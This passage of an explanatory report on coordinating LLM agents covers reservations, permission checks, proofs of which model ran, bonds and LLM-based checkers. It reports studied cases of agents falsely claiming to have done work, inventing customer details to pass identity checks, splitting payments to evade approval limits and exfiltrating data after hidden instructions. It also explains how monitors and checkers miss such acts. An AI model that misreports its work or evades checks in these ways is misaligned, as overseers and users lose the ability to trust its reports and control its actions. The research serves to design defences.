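Suppose A's machine also needs a delivery slot, which the seller's coordinator controls. Neither coordinator should commit unless the other does. The standard solution is two-phase commit, in which a separate program first checks whether both coordinators can commit. A coordinator that replies yes must hold its resource and can no longer back out. If both reply yes, the program sends both an instruction to commit. Otherwise, it sends both an instruction to cancel.

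If the organiser crashes after the budget coordinator has said yes, the coordinator can't pay, because the seller may have said no, and it can't release the money, because the organiser may have told the seller to commit just before crashing. The $45,000 stays frozen until the organiser recovers, and B has to wait.

A time limit would end the wait but could bring back the original failure. Suppose the budget coordinator releases the money after ten minutes and B spends $60,000. The organiser then recovers, and its records show that the seller committed to A's purchase, so the company again owes $105,000. An expiry time is safe with a single coordinator because the program that decides whether the reservation has expired also decides whether to pay, and can refuse a late commit.

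Any time limit on reservations still disadvantages some agents. If the limit is ten minutes, an agent that needs an hour to get its owner's approval always loses its reservation. Raising the limit to two hours gives that agent enough time, but it also means that an agent that crashes can block the others for two hours.

Many outside services don't offer two-phase commit, as Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix*. An email server, for example, can't guarantee that a message is ready to send and then wait for a final decision to send or cancel it.

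### Three ways refusal can go wrong

**Waiting can cause damage.** B's computing job may be able to wait until tomorrow, but if B needs the $60,000 to repair the cooling in an overheating data centre, every refusal adds to the damage. For a similar reason, power plants keep running when they lose contact with the grid operator. The company could set aside a separately capped emergency fund that B may use without asking.

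**The agent may be able to act without the coordinator's approval.** If A also has the company's credit card details, it can still spend money after the coordinator refuses, so the refusal protects only the shared budget. Information is even harder to control. Once A has read a confidential price list and sent it to a rival, refusing A's later requests cannot undo the disclosure.

**The agent may be between two irreversible steps.** Suppose A's $45,000 pays for a custom-built machine ($30,000) and a shipper ($15,000), both non-refundable. The seller will scrap the machine if the shipper doesn't collect it tonight. If the agent stops after the first payment, it has spent $30,000 for nothing, much as a car that brakes in the middle of an intersection becomes an obstacle.

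Mohammadi and colleagues say that software layered above the tools can't guarantee that two such actions either both happen or neither does. Their system, Atomix, retries the second action a limited number of times, then stops and records which one went through.

### Compensating actions and safe stopping points

A compensating action counteracts an earlier step, for example by cancelling a hotel booking after the flight falls through. The idea dates from a 1987 database design called Saga, and *POLAR* (2026) describes two adaptations for LLM agents. SagaLLM prepares the compensating actions when it builds the plan and runs them in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS has a separate agent that keeps a list of completed actions and undoes them. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies the principle to a whole task, which takes effect only if it meets all its conditions.

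Compensation often doesn't restore the original situation. A hotel may keep a cancellation fee, and a person who has read an email still knows what it said. Atomix therefore makes reversible bookings immediately and cancels them if necessary, but it holds back emails and transfers, which it can't reverse, until the whole task is ready to commit.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 failed or cancelled tasks that should not have sent an email. Atomix sent no emails, a system that relied on compensation sent 400, and one with no protection sent all 500. Two other methods also sent none but needed more code for each tool. When the researchers labelled the email tool incorrectly, Atomix sent 300, so its protection depends on each tool being labelled correctly.

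In a separate test on retail tasks, each call was set to fail with a probability of 30%. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks cleanly. Restarting from saved checkpoints did almost as well, at 53%, while the other methods reached at most 7%.

A safe stopping point is a moment when an agent can stop without leaving anything half done. A can stop safely before it pays for the machine or after it pays the shipper, but not in between. The coordinator should therefore decide before the first payment and reserve all $45,000 at once, so that it never has to refuse the second payment for lack of money. If another shipper offers refundable bookings, A can book the shipping first and pay for the machine last. It can then stop safely until it makes that final payment.

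### Systems that enforce rules outside the model

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a design in which ordinary code makes the decisions, as in the payment protocol AP2, and the model can only suggest actions from a fixed list. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system of this kind, the Open Agent Passport, which checks each action against a signed list of permissions and refuses by default, even if the checking service is unavailable. The median decision takes 53 milliseconds. In a public contest, people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a strict one.

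In the contest, fooling the model wasn't enough to get past the check. But Uchibeke describes the strict policy as having "zero capabilities" and a $0 limit, and a system that allows nothing will block every attack. The contest therefore doesn't show how well the passport separates good payments from bad ones. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the passport.

In *SAFEFLOW*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe a system that gives information a trust level, locks shared resources while an agent uses them, and logs actions so that it can recover from failures. They tested ten models from 2024 and 2025.

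| Test | Without SAFEFLOW | With SAFEFLOW |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions in 332 scenarios with deceptive content | 56.3% to 78.9% | 0% |
| Correctly completed tasks in the same scenarios | 4.8% to 31.0% | 92.2% to 99.4% |
| Successes in 25 scenarios with agents sharing resources | 0 to 5 | 15 to 25 |

The second and third rows matter because a system that refused everything would also have scored 0% in the first. But Li and colleagues designed both the system and the test, and they used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide when to change trust levels, so part of the protection depends on that model's judgement.

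Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a single check can't be enough, because some of the necessary information arrives later. For A's purchase, a first layer could check whether the owner wants this machine. Just before payment, a second could check whether the price or the balance has changed, and a third could monitor the payments themselves. If conditions fall outside what the system can handle, it restricts the agent or hands over to a person.

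If each layer's guarantee holds 99% of the time, all three hold at least 97% of the time, even if their failures are related (1 − 3 × 0.01 = 0.97). The proposal is an argument with a design sketch, and estimating the real probabilities remains an open problem.

### What refusal does to the task

An agent that can't find a permitted way to do its job may keep trying forbidden ones. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small open models on airline and retail customer service. A checker caught up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. They also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

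The refusals weren't the main cause of this poor result, since the same models completed at most 2.6% of tasks correctly and safely without a checker. The models often invented customer details to get past identity checks. The test also had an unsafe default of letting the agent's last proposal through after three refusals in a row, though this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the runs with a checker.

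Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and caution that nobody has replicated this finding. They also describe Agent-C, a system with better results that generates a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance with rules about the order of actions from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. A coordinator could similarly tell B that $55,000 is available now and when A's reservation will expire.

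### Splitting a forbidden task into permitted steps

Suppose the company requires the owner's approval for any payment above $50,000. B could avoid the rule by making two payments of $30,000. Uchibeke concedes that the Open Agent Passport could miss this because it judges each action separately. A draft of the next version adds running totals.

A running total can catch overspending across several payments, but other combinations of actions are harder to detect. In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), Pandey, Jain and colleagues found that an agent exceeded its user's consent in 22 of 60 runs, although each step was permissible on its own. Checking whether each action fitted the user's task didn't measurably help, but checking the steps together stopped every violation.

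*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction makes it copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but the paper's monitor can detect the problem because it records which data went into each file. It also blocks an action if part of that record is missing. For one agent, this reduced the share of unsafe actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

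Asking the owner to approve each action is a weak remedy if the owner sees only the last step. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge such requests. The volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe ones when shown an ordinary approval prompt, 32.5% when shown a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% when shown a summary of the combined effect. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance.

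Some violations don't show up even in a complete record of one task. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday if the user has a confidential interview on Monday, and Thursday if Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting. The user is free on both Tuesday and Thursday, so either offer looks acceptable by itself. Only comparing the two cases shows that the confidential information affected the choice.

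An assistant's offers can leak the reason a slot is busy, and a monitor that examines one run at a time provably can't catch this kind of leak without also raising false alarms. A coordinator could rerun the assistant with a different reason for the busy slot and compare the offers. Because LLM agents don't always give the same answer, the coordinator might need many reruns, and even then the evidence would only be statistical.

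## Which claims by LLM agents can be checked?

A camera can show where a car is, but many claims by LLM agents are about things that leave no physical trace. A coordinator can easily check who signed a message. With more effort, it can check which model wrote the message or what work an agent did, but it can't directly check what an agent intends.

| Claim | Evidence | Cost of checking | What remains unproved |
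|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: "I am agent X" | A signature made with X's key | Almost nothing | Who controls the key now |
| Authority: "My owner lets me spend $200" | A permission the owner signed | Almost nothing | Whether the owner wanted this purchase |
| Model: "I run model M" | Hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof | From very little to dozens of times the cost of the answer | Whether the answer is right |
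| State of the world: "The warehouse holds 500 units" | A meter, a camera or another party's records | Varies widely | Whether that source is correct |
| Work done: "I read all 40 files" | Logs, tests or repeating the work | From very little to the cost of the whole job | Any quality the check doesn't cover |
| Intention: "I will deliver on Friday" | Past conduct, or money at stake | The money tied up | What the agent will do |

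### Identity and authority

An agent proves its identity by signing messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature against the matching public key. Somebody else has to sign a credential that connects the key to an owner, such as "this key belongs to an agent of company C". Version 1.0 of the A2A protocol supports signed agent cards, which Albayaydh and Zhao describe as a defence against impersonation.

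An agent's authority can be checked through a chain of signatures. The chain starts with the owner's signed permission, like the open mandate for buying shoes under AP2. If the agent hires a second agent to arrange delivery, it signs a narrower permission, perhaps to spend $15 today. The shop checks each signature back to the owner, and checks that no permission is broader than the one before it, has expired or has been withdrawn.

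These checks take milliseconds, but they can't detect that an agent has been hijacked, because it still signs with the same key. Xu suggests that agents could also issue their own credentials, such as "I am model version X trained on dataset Y", but the signature on such a credential proves only that the agent made the claim.

### Which model produced the answer?

A provider can save money by quietly replacing the advertised model with a cheaper one, and a safety test of the original model then no longer applies. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, proving which version is running is feasible with current methods.

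Hardware attestation is the faster method. When a server starts, a chip computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The client compares the hash with the one it expects. The client must trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that NVIDIA's guarantee for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

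A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then writes the calculation behind an answer as equations and proves they all hold, while keeping the weights hidden.

The client can test the equations at random points instead of repeating the calculation. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than 3 points. If a provider substitutes a false polynomial for the true one and the client tests it at a point chosen at random from 2 billion, the probability that the test misses the substitution is at most 3 in 2 billion.

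Such proofs used to be very slow to produce. Xia and colleagues cite zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces one of them, FlashProve, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its costs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the other.

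| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Cost relative to running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | About 17 seconds | About 19 seconds |

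The two columns use different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Sable's proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. That adds little to the price of a $180 pair of shoes, but it is 64 times the price of an answer that an agent sells for a tenth of a cent, as in one of Xu's examples.

Sable's proofs gradually leak the model's weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. Its proofs also cover a version of the model converted to whole numbers, and that version's most likely next token matched the original's only 86.3% of the time. Solberg reports that a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, although an optional setting extends it to the whole reply.

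A method that takes less computation is to record a fingerprint of the model's internal values and compare it with one from a second run. *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests, with no false alarms. But the checker needs a copy of the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have.

Even a perfect proof that the right model produced an answer wouldn't make the answer true, because the model may have read a hidden instruction or a false stock report. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) explicitly excludes the truth of outside data from what its proof covers.

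### Checking a random sample

Song's design reduces the cost by checking only random parts of the calculation. The provider commits to a record of the whole calculation, so it can't repair the parts chosen for checking. If a share σ of the work is false and the proof covers k random parts,

probability of catching it = 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

If half the work is false, ten checks miss it only once in about 1,000 attempts. Song nevertheless requires 105 checks for each of three kinds of work. The provider derives the sample from its own record, so it can keep altering the record until the sample misses the false parts. Even with 2⁶⁴ attempts, 105 checks leave it a chance of at most

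2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

or about one in two trillion. The guarantee doesn't cover a provider that falsifies less than half. To lower that threshold to a tenth, Song would need 691 checks of each kind.

A coordinator needs far fewer checks if it picks the sample itself after the agent submits its work. As with the fake electricity customers, 30 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding a problem if a tenth of the work is false.

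### Did the agent do the work?

Agents often report work they haven't done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review sets of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. All the files fitted within each model's working memory, and nobody pressured the agents to lie.

In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have done a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read from every file.

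The researchers could detect this because they had a log of everything the agents opened. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the log, which made the test lenient and easy to run. The log has to come from the tools or the coordinator, because an agent could invent its own. A log also doesn't show whether the agent understood what it opened.

Claims about the outside world need to be checked against a different source, such as the bank's records when an agent says it has refunded a customer. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined thousands of simulated customer-service tasks. When agents failed at a task, they falsely claimed success 45% of the time in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the check may not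 explain the whole gap.

A second source, such as the customers whose demand cuts Ketchup Caddy claimed to sell, helps only if it doesn't profit from the lie.

### Escrow released on a test

With escrow, a third party holds the payment until the work passes a test. Mao and colleagues describe the Agent Commerce Protocol, in which a buyer agent and a seller agent sign an agreement and the buyer's money goes into escrow. An evaluator agent then judges the work, and the protocol pays the seller or refunds the buyer. A draft Ethereum standard, ERC-8183, also has a buyer, a seller and an evaluator. According to the proposal, agents on one platform had traded more than $3 million without escrow or verification, but nobody has audited that figure.

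Escrow is only as reliable as the test used to check the work. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write programs to check other agents' work. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of bad work but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of good work.

Suppose a job pays $100 and costs an honest agent $60 to do. The test accepts 70% of good work and 10% of worthless work, which costs nothing to produce. Both strategies then earn $10 on average:

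- honest work: 0.7 × $100 − $60 = $10
- worthless work: 0.1 × $100 = $10

A deposit that the agent loses on rejection would make honest work more profitable relative to worthless work, which is rejected more often. If the deposit exceeds about $11, worthless work loses money on average. Above about $33, honest work also loses money on average, because the test wrongly rejects 30% of it. These wrongful rejections limit how large a deposit the coordinator can require.

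### Replacing a claim about intention

No test can prove that an agent intends to deliver on Friday. Even if the agent is sincere when it promises, its owner may change its instructions before then. Song's design could prove that an agent ran with a particular hidden set of instructions, but not that it would follow them.

A coordinator can often replace a claim it can't check with one it can. For example, it can check that a buyer's money is in escrow instead of judging whether the buyer intends to pay. When there is no checkable substitute, it can ask for a bond, a sum the agent loses if its claim proves false.

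### How large a bond deters a lie?

Suppose a lie gains an agent g, and a check catches it with probability p. If caught, the agent gains nothing and loses a bond of B. On average, lying earns

(1 − p) × g − p × B

An honest agent gains nothing extra, so lying is worse than honesty if this amount is below zero, which means that

B > g × (1 − p) / p

If an agent would gain $100 by lying and has a 20% chance of being caught, the bond must exceed 100 × 0.8 / 0.2 = $400. If the agent could keep the $100 even when caught, the bond would have to exceed 100 / 0.2 = $500.

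| Chance of detection | Bond needed for a $100 lie |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than $100 |
| 20% | More than $400 |
| 5% | More than $1,900 |
| 1% | More than $9,900 |

The formula assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it maximizes its average profit, and that it knows the chance of detection. It also assumes that each bond covers one claim and that honest agents never lose theirs. If the coordinator wrongly took a $400 bond in 1% of honest deals, honest agents would lose an average of $4 a deal.

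An agent that copies itself can profit from lying if the copies share one bond. Suppose ten copies share a $400 bond and each tells a $100 lie at the same time, with a 20% chance of being caught. Together they gain 10 × 0.8 × $100 = $800 on average. The chance that at least one is caught is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, so they lose about $357 of the bond on average and come out $443 ahead. To prevent this, the coordinator has to freeze a separate bond for each open claim, much as it reserves money from a shared budget.

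A new agent with no assets may be unable to post a $400 bond, even if it is honest. Its owner or an insurer could post the bond instead, but if the insurer absorbs the loss without raising its premium, the bond no longer deters anyone.

Some agents don't respond to money. Llama 3.1 misstated its valuations in auctions even though it gained nothing by doing so. A hijacked agent is a bigger problem, because the attacker keeps the gain while the owner loses the bond. The bond can still compensate the victim and give the owner a reason to protect the agent better.

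### Why reputation is weak when names are cheap

Xu proposes that agents without money pledge their reputation, a public score based on past work. A reputation can act as a bond only up to the amount an agent would lose by starting again under a new name.

Suppose a trusted agent earns $50 a month more than a newcomer, and a newcomer needs six months to become trusted. A trusted agent that starts over under a new name loses $300, which isn't enough to deter the $100 lie in the example above. If newcomers had to wait a year, the loss would rise to $600, but every honest newcomer would lose that much too. If the coordinator treated newcomers and trusted agents alike, an agent would lose nothing by changing its name, so reputation wouldn't deter lying.

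In Xu's scheme, an agent can create its own identity as soon as it starts. Xu also wants permanent public records of misbehaviour, but an agent can escape its record by changing its name. Copies of an agent can raise one another's scores through sham deals, and an agent about to shut down has no future income to lose from a bad record. A fake car on a road is easier to check because it has to claim a position where nearby cars can look for it.

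### Who answers for the agent?

The alternative is to tie each agent to a person or company that can't easily start again under a new name. Chan and colleagues want this to be possible, whereas Xu wants agents to have identities that don't depend on any human. There are also compromises between the two.

| Design | Who pays for a lie | What trading partners learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
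| The agent issues its own identity | Nobody, beyond any bond | The agent's record | It can return under a new name |
| The credential names the owner | The owner | The owner's name in every deal | It exposes private people's habits |
| A registry keeps the owner's name secret until a dispute | The owner | Only that the registry knows the owner | The registry may leak or misuse names |
| Each person gets one pseudonym per service | The person loses access to that service | Only the pseudonym | Victims can't sue for damages |

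The privacy objection is strongest for individuals. A person's agent may book medical appointments, repay debts and donate to political causes. If each request carried the person's name, the businesses involved could combine their records into a detailed profile. A company that runs thousands of commercial agents has a much weaker case for anonymity.

Road authorities responded to a similar objection by giving cars temporary names, which let one attacker pose as several cars. Cryptography can avoid that problem by calculating each pseudonym from a person's secret and the name of the service. The person always has the same pseudonym at one service, so the service can ban them permanently, but two services can't tell that their pseudonyms belong to the same person. Somebody still has to make sure each person gets only one secret, and people could sell or lend theirs.

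An agent that makes only small purchases can stay anonymous if it posts a bond, but one that could cause more harm than its bond covers should have an owner whom a court can identify.

### When the checker is also an LLM

LLMs can check claims that ordinary code can't, such as whether a report answers the question, but they make many mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such errors, cites a test on maths problems in which an LLM accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Some checkers were also easy to fool. Llama-3-70B accepted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase in place of an answer 80.6% of the time on average, while OpenAI's newer o1 did so 6.0% of the time.

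Advani tested how well five models from 2024 and 2025 could detect agents' false claims of success. Given one false claim and one true one, the best model would have picked out the false one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models tended to accept confident closing messages. A simple program that looked at word patterns reached 83%, but it needed labelled examples from similar tasks.

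Adding more checkers helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. Each was wrong 28% to 36% of the time. Independent judges with those error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0%, barely better than its best member. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

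n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. For Kohli's panel, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

Better models don't remove this problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. The models were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as chance would predict.

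Evidence is mixed on whether models from different developers make better partners. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. In the 2026 study, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from one company. Adding weaker open models made the panel's errors more independent, but the majority vote of the three leading models alone was still slightly more accurate.

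For an agent economy, it matters even more whether a checker makes the same errors as the agent it checks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tended to accept wrong answers from themselves and from related models, especially when the models' answers were more similar. *Variation in Verification* (2025) adds that stronger models' errors are harder to spot, because a mistake early in their reasoning still leads to a consistent argument. A checker may therefore miss more errors as the agents it checks become stronger.

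Repeating the check doesn't remove a shared blind spot, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains. Suppose a checker always accepts 10% of an agent's false claims and catches each of the others 80% of the time. One check misses 28% of the false claims. If the errors were independent, five checks would miss only 0.28⁵, or 0.2%. In fact they miss

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 10%

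and no number of further checks improves on that.

Looking inside the models may not help either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested probes, small programs that read a model's internal values to judge whether a claim is true. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' written answers, and harder to detect.

Shared errors also raise the required bond. If a checker catches 20% of false claims in general but only 5% of those a particular agent tends to make, the bond for a $100 lie has to rise from $400 to $1,900. To estimate the catch rate for that agent, a coordinator needs a set of the agent's own false claims, confirmed as false by people or ordinary records, because artificial errors may be much easier to catch. Missed lies can also encourage more lying, since agents in Vaid's experiments readily copied a cheat that a check had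 accepted.
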